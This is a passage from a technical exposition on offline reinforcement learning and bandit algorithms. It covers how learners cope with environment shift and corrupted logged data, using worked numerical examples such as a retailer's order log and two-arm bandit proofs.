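The argument doesn't apply when one policy is best for every plausible shift. Grand-Clément notes that multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change which policies are optimal. If a new tax takes 30% of every weekly profit and refunds 30% of every loss, the best ordering rule for the old kettle stays the best. The retailer can use that rule without knowing whether the rate is 30% or 60%, although it would need the rate to predict its profit.

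The two-environment bound assumes that the learner has only two actions, so a compromise action can also weaken it. Suppose a third action yields 0.7 when d is 0 and 0.4 when d is 0.8. It loses 0.1 in both environments, compared with the 0.19 that was unavoidable without it. In general, a third action lowers the unavoidable loss if its own losses, as fractions of g₁ and g₂, add up to less than one. Here the sum is 0.1/0.3 + 0.1/0.5, or about 0.53. A real retailer may have many compromises available, such as a medium-sized order, so the two-action formula can overstate the loss from not knowing d.

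The loss is also smaller if the policy can react to what happens after deployment. In an example from Grand-Clément, a decision-maker faces the same choice every second period. One action leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but the decision-maker doesn't know which is which. The best policy that ignores the past tosses a fair coin each time and earns about 2.37 when γ is 0.9. A policy that tosses the coin only for the first choice, then repeats the action if it was rewarded and switches if it wasn't, earns about 4.29. A decision-maker who knew the right action from the start could earn at most 4.74. The remaining loss of 0.45 equals the loss that the two-environment formula gives for the first choice alone.

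The learner can write down this policy before deployment, without any knowledge of the shift, because the first reward will reveal everything the learner needs to know. A single reward seldom reveals that much in real environments, and Zhang and Sinclair prove a separate impossibility theorem for learners that keep interacting without a bound on the shift.

### Choosing a radius is different from estimating a shift

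The learner can still issue a certificate for a radius that the designer chooses. In the safe-or-risky example, the risky action will earn at least 0.6 if the shift is at most 0.2, and this conditional statement is true whatever the actual shift is.

In the standard robust problem, such as the one Shi and Chi study, the radius is part of the objective. At a radius of 0.2, the best robust action in the example is the risky one, with a worst case of 0.6. At a radius of 0.4, it is the safe one, because the risky action's worst case falls to 0.4. Both answers are correct, because each radius defines a different problem. The data therefore cannot show which radius is right, much as traffic records cannot show how willing a traveller is to risk missing a flight.

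In *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021) also treat the size of the uncertainty set as the decision-maker's choice, even though their sets cover only estimation error. In one of their examples, a player draws 50 balls with replacement from an urn, guesses the urn's share of black balls, and receives one minus the squared error. One rule is to guess the sample share. A more cautious rule moves that guess a tenth of the way towards one half. The cautious rule has the better worst case, but the plain one does better on average if all shares are equally likely. So the right amount of caution depends on the player's criterion, even without an environment shift.

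The log still matters in the robust problem because it locates the centre of the uncertainty set. Without that, the data may have no effect on the decision. In Montiel Olea and colleagues' main example, a planner who wants the best worst case over every possible state of the world, including those the data make very unlikely, keeps the status quo whatever the data show.

A retailer who relies on a certificate for the new kettle, however, is assuming that the shift is no larger than the certificate's radius, and can't use the old log to check that assumption.

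### Logs with more than one environment

The argument weakens if some records come from the new environment, or if the log spans several environments and the retailer can assume that the new one will differ from them about as much as they differ from each other. Data from several environments isn't enough by itself. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) proves that in general no learner can use multiple sources to do better than the target's own samples allow, even when a learner that knew how to rank the sources by relevance could do far better.

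Records from the new environment must also contain the right information. In a related problem called domain adaptation, a program learns to classify inputs from labelled examples in one setting and unlabelled examples in another. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) points out that even unlimited samples give the correct labels only for inputs that occur in the first setting. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a theorem in which the two settings have similar inputs and the same correct labels, but the program's error rate in the second can exceed one half with high probability. A retailer has a similar problem if it has counted the visitors to a new shop but doesn't know what they would buy.

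## If part of the dataset is corrupted, must the learner know how much?

Unlike a retailer launching a new kettle, a retailer whose log contains false records will run its policy in the environment that produced the genuine rows, so most of the log is evidence about the right environment. The learner doesn't know which rows are false, or how many. Zhang and colleagues proved that a learner doesn't need to know the number of false rows if the log covers every action well, but that no learner can adapt to an unknown number if coverage is only partial.

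Zhang and colleagues assume an adversary who reads the clean log before replacing up to a fraction ε of its rows, and who can therefore target the rows whose removal does the most damage. This adversary is harsher than the one in Huber's contamination model, the classical model in robust statistics, where each record is false with probability ε regardless of what the genuine record would have been.

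### How much damage a few false rows can do

Zhang and colleagues study linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features of each state-action pair. An ordinary table with a separate entry for every pair is a special case, where d is the number of pairs. For every learner, they prove, there is a problem with H steps in which the learned policy has a substantial chance of falling short of the best one by an amount proportional to

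d · H · ε

The factor d arises because all the pairs share one log. With 100 pairs, at least one pair has no more than 1% of the rows, or five of the retailer's 500. An adversary with an ε of 0.002 may alter only one row in the log, but it can choose one of those five. That pair's data is then 20% corrupted, which is d times ε.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the false row can raise the average of the five by up to 0.2. Suppose this rare action is ahead of a common one by 0.1 in the log. That lead could be real, or the false row could have added 0.2 to an action that is really behind by 0.1. Whichever action the learner chooses, it loses 0.1 in one of the two cases. In the problem that Zhang and colleagues construct, the learner can repeat its chosen action for most of the H steps, which multiplies the loss by roughly H.

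Once ε reaches 1/d, the adversary can replace every row about the rarest pair. When estimating a single mean from contaminated data, the error need not grow with the number of dimensions. But a tabular learner must estimate a separate mean for each pair, and the adversary can concentrate all its corruption on one of them.

Collecting more rows in the same proportions doesn't remove this loss, and neither does knowing ε. A learner that knows the adversary could alter one row in 500 still can't tell whether it altered one of those five. The bound holds even for a learner that chose how often the log would contain each pair, and for an adversary that alters only rewards. Some of the loss therefore comes from the corruption itself, so a fair test of the effect of not knowing ε must compare the learner with one that knows ε and faces the same corruption.

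### A well-covered log

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the value of every action with a robust regression, meaning one whose error stays within a known multiple of the corruption level, and picks the action with the highest estimate. If every pair has at least a share ξ of the rows, the algorithm needs no penalty. Leaving out constants, its suboptimality is at most

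(σ + H) · √( H³ · poly(d) / (ξ²N) ) + (σ + H) · H² · ε/ξ

where σ measures the noise in the rewards, N is the number of rows and poly(d) is some power of d. (For linear problems in general, ξ is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix.) The term with N vanishes as the log grows, and the term with ε remains. Because ξ can't exceed 1/d, the remaining term is at least of order dε, which agrees with the lower bound apart from powers of H.

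This algorithm takes neither ε nor ξ as an input, so the retailer can run it without knowing how many rows are false, and the loss will be small if few of them are. The regression method must also work without ε, but this is often easy to arrange. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a plain average is enough, since replacing a tenth of the rows moves it by at most a tenth. For harder cases, Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, point to Lepski's method, which compares estimators designed for different levels of corruption and works in most settings.

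The guarantee says nothing useful once ε exceeds ξ, because the adversary can then replace all the evidence about the rarest pair.

### A penalty that contains the corruption level

With partial coverage, the learner needs pessimism, and the penalty has to cover the error that the adversary caused as well as sampling error. Zhang and colleagues use the following penalty at each step:

Γ(s, a) = √c · [ (σ + H)·√H·poly(d)/√N + (σ + H + 2H√d)·√ε + √(dλ) ] · √( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ )

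Here φ is the feature vector of the pair (s, a), and c depends on δ, the chance of failure that the user accepts. The matrix Λ is the average of φφᵀ over the rows for that step plus (ε + λ) times the identity matrix, all multiplied by three-fifths. λ is of order dH·log(N/δ)/N, so it shrinks as the dataset grows.

The last factor is large when few rows resemble the pair in question. Inside the brackets, the terms with N and λ cover sampling error and vanish with more data. The term with √ε covers the adversary and stays. In a table with many rows, what remains of the penalty is proportional to

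H · √( ε / (ν(s, a) + ε) )

where ν(s, a) is the pair's share of the rows. With H at 1 and ε at 0.02, this expression is 0.30 for an action with 20% of the rows and 0.82 for one with 1%. At an ε of 0 it is zero for both.

By the pessimism lemma, if the noise in the rewards is modest, the loss on a very large log is at most of order H²d√(κε), where κ is the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy. The learner doesn't have to know κ, but it does have to know ε or an upper bound on it. An upper bound replaces ε in the guarantee, so one that is four times too high doubles the limit on the loss.

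The square root may be avoidable. The lower bound grows in proportion to ε, and when ε is 0.01, its square root is ten times as large. An earlier penalty from online learning is proportional to ε/ν(s, a) in the tabular case. It is smaller than the square-root penalty for pairs whose share of the rows exceeds ε, but it grows rapidly for rarer pairs. Zhang and colleagues simulated a million rows with an ε of 0.01 and compared both penalties with the largest error an adversary could cause. The earlier penalty was close to that error when coverage was good and far above it when coverage was poor. Their own penalty stayed moderate throughout but was never close to the error.

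### Two worlds that produce the same log

Zhang and colleagues use only a two-armed bandit with rewards of 0 or 1 to prove that no learner can adapt to an unknown ε when coverage is partial.

Suppose a log has 1,000 rows, about 100 of which are for arm 1. The average logged reward is 1.0 for arm 1 and 0.5 for arm 2. At least two worlds are consistent with this log.

| | Clean world | Falsified world |
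|---|---|---|
| True mean of arm 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| True mean of arm 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The adversary's work | None | Changed each arm-1 reward from 0 to 1 |
| Better arm | Arm 1 | Arm 2 |
| Coverage coefficient of the better arm | 10 | About 1.1 |

The proof runs as follows:

1. Assume that the learner's loss vanishes on clean data as the log grows. In the clean world it must then choose arm 1 almost every time, given enough rows.
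2. In the falsified world, the adversary has an ε of 0.1 and can alter 100 rows. The behaviour policy picks arms at random, so the number of arm-1 rows varies, but it is 100 or fewer slightly more than half the time. The adversary can then change all of them.
3. The resulting log is exactly as likely as it would have been in the clean world. The learner has nothing else to go on, so it chooses arm 1 again and loses 0.5.

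In the general version, arm 1 has a share p of the rows, and its true mean is ½ + ε/(2p) in the clean world and ½ − ε/(2p) in the falsified one. Trusting the log leads to a loss of ε/(2p), and the two logs provably coincide with probability at least one in four. If p equals ε, the loss is 0.5 however small ε is, so one false row in a million can cause that loss if only one row in a million concerns arm 1. With ε at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.25 when arm 1 has a fifth of the rows and to 0.1 when it has half of them.

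The learner in this proof knows that the corruption level is either 0 or 0.1, but not which.

### What the theorem leaves possible

An upper bound of 0.1 on the corruption level lets the learner choose an action with a guarantee, even though the bound holds in both worlds and so doesn't help the learner tell them apart. If up to 100 rows may be false, arm 1's true mean could be anything from 0 to 1. About 450 of arm 2's 900 rows show a reward of 1, and at least 350 of those are genuine, so arm 2's mean is at least about 0.39, apart from sampling error. A cautious learner therefore chooses arm 2.

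That choice is right in the falsified world but loses 0.5 in the clean one, no matter how long the log is. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only to learners whose loss vanishes on all clean data. Zhang and colleagues' own guarantee is also useful only in the falsified world. Apart from constants, its bound √(κε) is about 0.33 for arm 2 in the falsified world but 1 for arm 1 in the clean world, which is uninformative because rewards can't exceed 1.

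Choosing at random does not help the learner either. The learner loses 0.5 from either mistake, so by the two-environment formula every learner loses at least 0.25 on average in one of the worlds, provided the adversary has enough rows to work with.

The proof also relies on the learner not knowing how well the log covers the better arm. If the retailer knew that the best arm's coverage coefficient was at most 5, it would know that the best arm accounts for at least a fifth of the rows. Arm 1 has only a tenth, so the retailer could rule out the clean world and choose arm 2 without knowing anything about ε.

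For bandits, this extends to a general rule. Let K be a known upper bound on the coefficient, and suppose the adversary can alter only rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. The learner discards every arm that has less than 1/K of the rows, then picks the remaining arm with the highest average reward. The adversary can change the difference between two remaining averages by at most Kε, so the loss is at most Kε plus sampling error. The learner must know K to apply this rule, but it doesn't need to know ε.

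A retailer might be able to justify such a limit, for example if experienced managers would surely have placed the best order fairly often. The rule seems harder to extend to problems with many states, because a good policy may visit some states only rarely, and those states can have very few rows even when the policy's coefficient is small.

### Why trying the rare arm helps

A learner that interacts with the environment can change how many records each arm has. Suppose it tries both arms equally often for 1,000 rounds, and the adversary may again falsify 100 results. Arm 1 now has 500 records, so the adversary can move its average by at most 0.2. Arm 1's average is therefore at most 0.2 in the falsified world, well below arm 2's 0.5, and at least 0.8 in the clean world. If the adversary falsifies some of arm 2's results, it can falsify fewer of arm 1's, and the right arm still has the higher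 average, so the learner can identify it without knowing ε.

Zhang and colleagues cite an online algorithm that achieves a loss of order √(κε) at any corruption level, without knowing that level. It must be given in advance an exploration policy that reaches enough of the environment. The best result they knew of without such a policy also doesn't require knowing the level, but it tolerates corruption only up to order 1/√T over T episodes, or about 1% for 10,000 episodes.

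### Estimating well without knowing how well

Statisticians have met a similar problem with confidence intervals, which are ranges that contain an unknown quantity with a stated probability. Smooth probability densities are easier to estimate than rough ones, but Low (1997), in *On nonparametric confidence intervals*, proved that intervals for a smooth density can't shrink at a faster rate if they must remain valid for rougher densities too. Some additional assumptions, such as a restriction on the density's shape, allow shorter intervals. *Minimax and Adaptive Inference in Nonparametric Function Estimation* (2012) reports that adaptive intervals often don't exist even when there are only two classes of function to adapt to. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' proof needs only two possible corruption levels.

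Luo and Gao obtained a similar result for corrupted data. Take 10,000 readings from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and let a fraction ε of them be false in Huber's sense. With 95% probability, the sample median is within about

2.57 · (1.36/√n + ε)

of the true mean, where n is the number of readings. This is 0.035 if all the readings are genuine and 0.16 if 5% are false. Anyone can compute the median without knowing ε, and its error is of the best possible order. But nobody can state its margin of error without knowing ε, and the data don't reveal ε.

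Luo and Gao then ask how short an interval can be if it must be valid for every corruption level up to 5%. Apart from constants, the answer is

1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε))

The part that depends on n remains even when every reading is genuine, and it shrinks extremely slowly. Someone who knows the data are clean can halve the interval by increasing the number of readings from 10,000 to 40,000, whereas someone who can't rule out corruption needs the fourth power of the original number, or 10¹⁶.

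With rewards of 0 or 1, the interval may not shrink at all as the sample grows. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (Cho, Luo and Gao, 2025) considers a sequence in which 10% of the records are ones. The true rate could be 0.1 with no false records, or 0 with 10% false records. Any valid interval must include both rates, so it is at least 0.1 long at every sample size. The argument is nearly the same as the two-arm proof, but uses a single arm.

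Some data do settle the matter. If fewer than half the records are false in Huber's sense, a sequence of 1,000 0s shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.015. An adversary who reads the records first could invalidate this inference by changing every 1 to a 0, provided there are few enough 1s.

Recent results suggest that the problem is general. In *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, Wang, Chai and Gao (2026) study a weaker adversary that can shift the mean of a reading but can't remove the measurement noise. Not knowing ε still lengthens the intervals, although it doesn't worsen the best estimate. If the noise's standard deviation, σ, is also unknown, no adaptive interval from n readings can be shorter than the order of σ/n^(1/8). With a hundred million readings, that is still about a tenth of σ.

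Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, extend the comparison to d unknown means. A fast algorithm can estimate the means without knowing ε, and its error, √(d/n) + ε, is of the best possible order. The smallest valid confidence set has a diameter of order 1/√(log(n/d)) + 1/√(log(1/ε)) and seems hard to compute. They show that, for a broad class of algorithms, reaching a diameter of 1/√m takes either exponentially many queries to the data or a precision that requires about dᵐ samples (up to a constant in the exponent), and halving the diameter quadruples m.

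These results help explain why coverage matters so much to Zhang and colleagues' learner. With a well-covered log, the learner only has to estimate each action's value and pick the highest, which it can do without ε. With a poorly covered log, it also has to judge how wrong each estimate could be. A valid penalty is in effect half the length of a confidence interval, so when the error is hard to state, it is also hard to choose an action. Even with a well-covered log, the retailer can't say how good the resulting policy is without a limit on ε.

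Luo and Gao's interval is a candidate for a penalty because it shrinks without knowledge of ε, but its construction assumes normally distributed noise and at most 5% false readings. An adversary who concentrates on a rare action can easily corrupt more than 5% of that action's rows.

### Methods that assume a level, or set it by trial

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, extend the theory to neural networks and other nonlinear models. They measure corruption by ζ, the sum of how far the adversary changed the reward and the expected future value at each step, so a profit that is wrong by a cent adds very little. Their adversary also acts during data collection, so a false state can affect everything the data collector does afterwards.

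Their algorithm gives less weight to records about unusual states and actions, where a false record does the most damage. A record keeps its full weight if its uncertainty, a measure of how little information the other records provide about it, is below a threshold α. Above the threshold, its weight is proportional to α divided by the uncertainty. In the theory, α is inversely proportional to ζ, so a user who declares more corruption reduces the weight of more records. Each weight depends on all the others, so the algorithm recomputes them until they are nearly stable.

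For linear problems with n logged episodes, the part of the loss due to corruption is then of order dζ/n. Ye and colleagues show that no learner can improve on this order, even one that knows ζ. A bound with √(ζ/n) instead of ζ/n would be ten times larger when ζ/n is 0.01.

But the result in this form requires a log that explores every direction in the feature space, which is close to the full coverage under which Zhang and colleagues' algorithm works without being given the corruption level. So for linear problems of this kind, the need for ζ seems to come from Ye and colleagues' method rather than from the problem itself.

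They offer two ways around the requirement. One is to set α in proportion to 1/√n. Results from online learning suggest this should keep the loss at the same order as with clean data, as long as ζ is at most of order √n. This still assumes an upper bound on the corruption, and the average corruption allowed per episode shrinks as the log grows. Ignoring constants, it is 0.01 with 10,000 episodes and 0.001 with a million. The other way is to tune α by trial, as they do in their experiments.

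Those experiments used three simulated walking or hopping robots and four kinds of corruption. Their method averaged a score of 2,213 with the weights and 1,084 without them. The weights clearly help, but tuning requires a way to score each setting. In the two-arm example, a score computed from the log would favour arm 1 in both worlds, and only trying the arms would show the difference. Ye and colleagues list finding a provably robust method for an unknown corruption level as an open problem.

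### Methods that run without a level

In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) added noise to 30% of the records in a log and tested several existing algorithms. Pessimistic methods that use many neural networks did badly. Plain imitation of the behaviour policy lost only 0.4% of its performance on average, but it performed less well to begin with because it doesn't try to improve on the logged decisions. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) withstood false states, actions and rewards fairly well, but not false next states.

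IQL imitates logged actions selectively, weighting each one by exp(β · A), where A is the action's estimated advantage over average play in that state and the user chooses β. Yang and colleagues built a sturdier version, Robust IQL, by rescaling the states, using a Huber loss to reduce the influence of extreme errors, and replacing the minimum of several networks' estimates with a low quantile. The version of IQL analyzed in the theory does not take the corruption level as an input.

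A calculation with the two-arm log shows that IQL doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem. If IQL learns the logged averages exactly, its probability of choosing arm 1 depends on β as follows.

| β | Probability of arm 1 | Loss in the clean world | Loss in the falsified world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain imitation) | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.47 |

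With β at 1, IQL is fairly safe from the adversary because it mostly repeats the actions in the log. But it loses 0.42 on clean data, and that loss doesn't shrink as the log grows. Raising β reduces this loss and increases the loss the adversary can cause by the same amount. So the user doesn't have to state a corruption level, but still has to decide how far to trust the log when choosing β. The Huber loss wouldn't help here, because all of arm 1's records agree and none of them looks extreme.

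Yang and colleagues' theorem about IQL with β set to 1 compares the policy learned from corrupted data with the one IQL would have learned from clean data, not with the best policy that the log covers. In the falsified world, IQL chooses arm 1 about 15% of the time, and it would have done so about 6% of the time had the log been genuine, so by this standard the loss from corruption is only about 0.05. The theorem also requires adequate coverage both before and after the corruption, and its corruption term vanishes only if the corruption per record does. It therefore shows that IQL is stable, which is weaker than showing that it is adaptive.

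Several later papers build on this work or compare their methods with it. *ADG* (2025) uses a diffusion model, the kind used in many image generators, to repair a corrupted log before learning from it. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) changes how IQL and Robust IQL train their networks, favouring solutions that still work well after small changes to the network's parameters. It reports better scores under random and adversarial corruption. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) continues training after deployment.

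The main tests in *ADG* corrupt 30% of the data, and those in *Robust Policy Expansion* corrupt 30% of the offline data and 50% of the online data. Such tests can show that a method handles heavily corrupted data, but adaptivity would require it to match, at every level of corruption, a learner that knows the level, and the tests can't show that. Random noise is also much easier to handle than an adversary who targets the rarest action.

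*Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) instead requires a small set of records that someone has checked. It trains a classifier to distinguish these from the rest of the log, then imitates mainly the records that resemble them. It needs no prior knowledge of how the adversary works. In the two-arm example, arm 1 always gives a reward of 1 in the clean world and 0 in the falsified one, so a single genuine record of arm 1 would settle the choice, while even a thousand genuine records of arm 2 would not.

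## Does later interaction with the real environment remove the need to know?

A learner that keeps interacting with the new environment can safely do without knowing how different the old data are, because it can collect new data and ignore the old. But old data are valuable because they spare the learner some trials of poor options, and checking the old data takes those same trials. Cheung and Lyu formalized this conflict in a theorem about bandits.

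### Two prices and a million visitors

In Cheung and Lyu's setting, the learner first receives offline records for each arm and then chooses an arm in each of T rounds. Only the rewards from those rounds count. The baseline is UCB, which adds a margin to each arm's online average and picks the arm with the highest total. The margin shrinks as the learner tries the arm more often.

With two arms whose means differ by g, UCB's regret is at most of order (log T)/g. If the learner knows that the offline and online distributions are identical, existing algorithms reduce this to (log T)/g − m·g, where m is the number of offline records for the worse arm. Cheung and Lyu asked whether one algorithm could achieve the smaller regret when the distributions match and UCB's regret when they don't.

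Suppose the company in Singapore offers either a low or a high price to each of a million visitors to its website. Profit per visitor is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $1. In the American data, the high price earned 3.2 cents less per visitor than the low price, and there were so many visitors that sampling error is negligible. Two possible worlds are consistent with these data.

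| | Aligned world | Misleading world |
|---|---|---|
| High price minus low price, America | −3.2 cents | −3.2 cents |
| High price minus low price, Singapore | −3.2 cents | +3.2 cents |
| Better price in Singapore | Low | High |

The low price earns the same in both countries and both worlds. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose a learner trusts the American data enough to keep its regret in the aligned world to about $8. Each offer of the high price costs 3.2 cents there, so the learner can make only about 240 such offers on average.
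2. Those offers are its only evidence about which world it is in. The average profit from 240 visitors has a standard error of 6.4 cents, and the two worlds also differ by 6.4 cents. Chance alone often produces a difference that large.
3. In the misleading world, the learner will therefore often stay with the low price and lose 3.2 cents on nearly every visitor, or about $32,000 in total.

To make the second step exact, Cheung and Lyu compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between everything the learner might observe in the two worlds. It is a sum over arms:

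Σ (expected online trials) · (online divergence) + Σ (offline records) · (offline divergence)

The expected number of trials is taken in the aligned world. The American data have the same distribution in both worlds, so the offline divergence is zero, and the second sum stays zero even with infinitely many records. Only the high price contributes to the first sum, and its 240 trials add up to a divergence of about ½. By a standard inequality, the chance of offering the high price to most visitors in the aligned world, plus the chance of failing to offer it to most visitors in the misleading world, is at least ½·e^(−1/2), or about 0.30, so the learner can't be reliable in both worlds.

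In the general version, Proposition 3.1, the gap in the aligned world is T^(−β), where β is between 0 and ½. The learner's regret there is at most C·T^(β−ε)·log T for some constant C. In this formula ε is an exponent that measures how much the learner saves compared with UCB, not a corruption level. For large enough T, its regret in the misleading world is at least

T^(1−β) · e^(−2)/4 − C · T^(β−ε) · log T

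The two regret figures correspond to T = 1,000,000, β = 0.25, ε = 0.2 and C = 0.28. With these values, a regret of at most about 8 in the aligned world implies a regret of at least about 1,060 in the misleading one. The proof gives e^(−1/2) where the proposition has e^(−2), which raises the lower bound in the misleading world to about 4,800.

UCB's regret bound is about 430 in either world if we ignore its constant factor. Constants matter at this scale, so the growth rates are more informative. If T becomes 10,000 times larger, UCB's regret grows with T^β, by a factor of 10 apart from the logarithm, while the lower bound for the learner that trusted the American data grows with T^(1−β), by a factor of 1,000.

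The company could test the American data by offering the high price to several thousand visitors, but it hoped to avoid those trials, and in the aligned world each one costs 3.2 cents. Sales at the low price are free evidence, but the company can learn nothing from them about the high price unless it assumes that demand at the two prices shifts together.

A second theorem of Cheung and Lyu's shows that the choice isn't all or nothing. Consider a learner whose regret is at most of order Tᵖ in every environment. If it has no useful bound on the shift, it must try the worse arm at least about

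2(1 − p) · (log T)/g²

times when T is large. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.75 halves this minimum. But with a million rounds, it also raises Tᵖ from 1,000 to about 31,600, so the learner gives up a great deal of protection for the chance to halve its exploration.

### MIN-UCB

Cheung and Lyu's own algorithm, MIN-UCB, takes a valid bias bound V as an input. In every round it computes two upper limits for each arm's online mean:

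online index = online average + √(2L/n)

pooled index = average of all records + √(2L/(n + m)) + V · m/(n + m)

Here n is the number of online trials of the arm, m is the number of offline records for it, and L is a term that grows logarithmically with time. The last term of the pooled index allows for bias in the offline records. If nine-tenths of the records are offline and their mean may be wrong by V, the pooled average may be wrong by nine-tenths of V. MIN-UCB takes the smaller of the two indices for each arm, then chooses the arm for which this value is highest.

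Suppose L is 10 and an arm has 10 online trials and 1,000 offline records. The amounts added to the two averages are as follows.

| Bias bound V | Added to the online average | Added to the pooled average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.41 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 2.12 |

If the arm has averaged 0.6 online and 0.5 offline, the pooled average is about 0.50. With V at 0.05, the online index is 2.01 and the pooled index is 0.69. MIN-UCB uses 0.69, so it will stop trying this arm once it has reliably estimated another arm's average reward at 0.8. With V at 2, the pooled index is 2.62, so MIN-UCB uses the online index of 2.01, as UCB would.

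The old records help less as new ones arrive. If L stays at 10 and V is 0.05, the online margin becomes the smaller of the two margins after about 2,400 trials.

Taking the smaller index is safe because each is very likely to be at least the arm's true mean, so the smaller one is too. This requires a valid V, since otherwise the pooled index can fall below the true mean and make the learner abandon a good arm. A valid V that is far too large doesn't cause this problem. In Cheung and Lyu's simulations with four arms, MIN-UCB beat UCB when V was small and matched it when V was large. A variant that always used the pooled index was less robust. With 1,000 offline records and V at 2, that variant would still add 1.1 to an arm's average after 1,000 online trials, while the online index would add only 0.14.

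### How small must the bound be?

Cheung and Lyu's regret bound shows how much an offline record is worth. For an arm whose online mean is g below the best arm's, let

ω = V + (offline mean − online mean)

Each offline record of that arm then saves (1 − ω/g)² online trials, or none if ω is at least g. This is the saving in the regret bound, ignoring constants, and the total saving can't exceed the number of trials the arm would otherwise need. Suppose the gap is 0.2 and the arm's mean hasn't changed.

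| Bias bound V | Online trials saved by 1,000 offline records |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | about 560 |
| 0.10 | 250 |
| 0.15 | about 60 |
| 0.20 or more | 0 |

So even perfectly accurate old data don't help with this arm unless the learner can rule out a shift as large as the gap. A bound of 0.15 on the shift would help the learner discard a terrible arm but would barely help it choose between two good ones.

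The direction of the bias also matters. Suppose V is 0.1 and the old data understate the worse arm's mean by 0.1. Then ω is 0, and each record counts as much as an online trial. If the data overstate the mean by 0.1, ω is 0.2 and the records save no online trials. Old data that make a bad arm look even worse help the learner drop it, so biased data can be more useful than accurate data. MIN-UCB gets this benefit even though it can't tell which way the data are biased. Cheung and Lyu's lower bound contains almost the same saving, so other methods with the same V can't do much better.

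A bound that holds for every possible gap is harder to improve. With K arms and m offline records for each, MIN-UCB's regret is at most of order

min { √(KT), T · ( 1/√(T/K + m) + V ) }

apart from logarithms. The second expression can be the smaller only if V is below √(K/T). For two arms, that is 0.14 over 100 rounds, 0.014 over 10,000 and 0.0014 over a million. Over a long period, the worst case is a gap so small that the arms are hard to tell apart, and a rough bound doesn't help with such a gap. A short launch therefore has more to gain from a rough bound than a long one does. Here too, Cheung and Lyu prove a lower bound that matches up to a logarithmic factor.

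It is tempting to start with some V and adjust it as online results come in. Cheung and Lyu point out that their impossibility theorem rules out beating UCB this way while keeping its guarantee, because the adjusted V would depend only on data that the learner already has. They also discuss ARROW-CB, an algorithm that Chicheng Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, which needs no bias bound. It tries several ways of weighting old data against new. For ordinary bandits, however, its regret guarantee is at least of order K^(1/3)·T^(2/3). With two arms and a million rounds this is about 12,600, compared with about 1,400 for √(KT), so the guarantee is worse than that of an algorithm which ignores the old data. (It can be better in problems where the learner sees information about each customer before choosing.)

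Without a finite V, then, a learner can still match online-only learning, but it can't also be sure of gaining from good offline data.

### Finding the best arm

Rewards earned during learning don't always matter. A clinical trial, for example, may aim to identify the best treatment with 95% confidence using as few new patients as possible. Although trying a poor treatment carries no extra penalty here, old data is harder to use than when rewards matter, because the 95% guarantee must hold in every possible environment.

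Suppose the first of two treatments has a true mean 0.1 higher than the second, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the old data are accurate. In an alternative world, the old data are the same, but the second treatment is now slightly better than the first. To be right 95% of the time in both worlds, the learner has to tell them apart using new patients alone, because the old data are identical. A standard inequality for such tests requires at least about 420 new patients on the second treatment. A similar alternative, in which the first treatment has become worse, requires at least about 420 on the first. Old records don't reduce either number, however many there are.

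Yang and colleagues prove their impossibility theorem with a different pair of worlds. They show that any method that needs far fewer online samples than usual when the old data are accurate will need far more than usual in some other world. In their construction, the old data also differ between the two worlds, and the second arm has a limited number of old records. They add that the conclusion holds with infinite old data. That doesn't follow from their proposition as stated, but the argument with identical old data supports it.

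LUCB-H computes online and pooled versions of both the upper and lower limits for each arm, and keeps the tighter version of each limit. In every round, it tries the two arms with the highest upper limits. It stops when the leader's lower limit is at least the runner-up's upper limit. Its guarantee shows a benefit from old records of a worse arm only if ω is less than a quarter of the gap, a stricter condition than MIN-UCB's.

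LUCB-H was tested on five arms. The best had a mean of 0.8 and the other four had a mean of 0.4, with V set to 0.2 for those four. When the old data gave the weaker arms a mean of 0.2, ω was 0, and LUCB-H needed significantly fewer trials than the same method without old data. When the old data gave them a mean of 0.6, the bias was just as large, but ω was 0.4 and the old data made hardly any difference.

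### Other ways to supply the knowledge

Thompson sampling is a popular bandit method that doesn't seem to need a bias bound. In every round, it draws one value from a probability distribution it keeps over each arm's mean, then chooses the arm with the highest draw. A learner can use old data to form the starting distributions, or priors. This works well if the environment hasn't changed. But Cheung and Lyu cite results by Liu and Li from 2016 and by Simchowitz and colleagues from 2021 showing that, with wrong priors, Thompson sampling generally does worse than good online methods that have no old data.

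Suppose each of two arms has 1,000 old records with a standard deviation of 1, and the second arm's old average is 0.5 below the first's. If the learner treats those records as if they were new, the difference between the two draws has a standard deviation of about 0.045. The learner would pick the second arm only if that difference fell about eleven standard deviations from its mean. In a million rounds it would almost certainly never try that arm, even if the arm had become the better one.

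The learner could fix this with a wider prior, for example by counting the 1,000 records as only ten. But to choose the width, someone has to judge how much the environment may have changed, so the width plays the same role as V.

In *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Qu, Shi and colleagues study problems with many states and also find that, without information about the shift, old data can't reduce the number of new samples required in the worst case. Their algorithm uses a known minimum size for any shift that occurs, rather than a maximum. It assumes that each pair of state and action behaves either exactly as it did before or differently by at least that amount.

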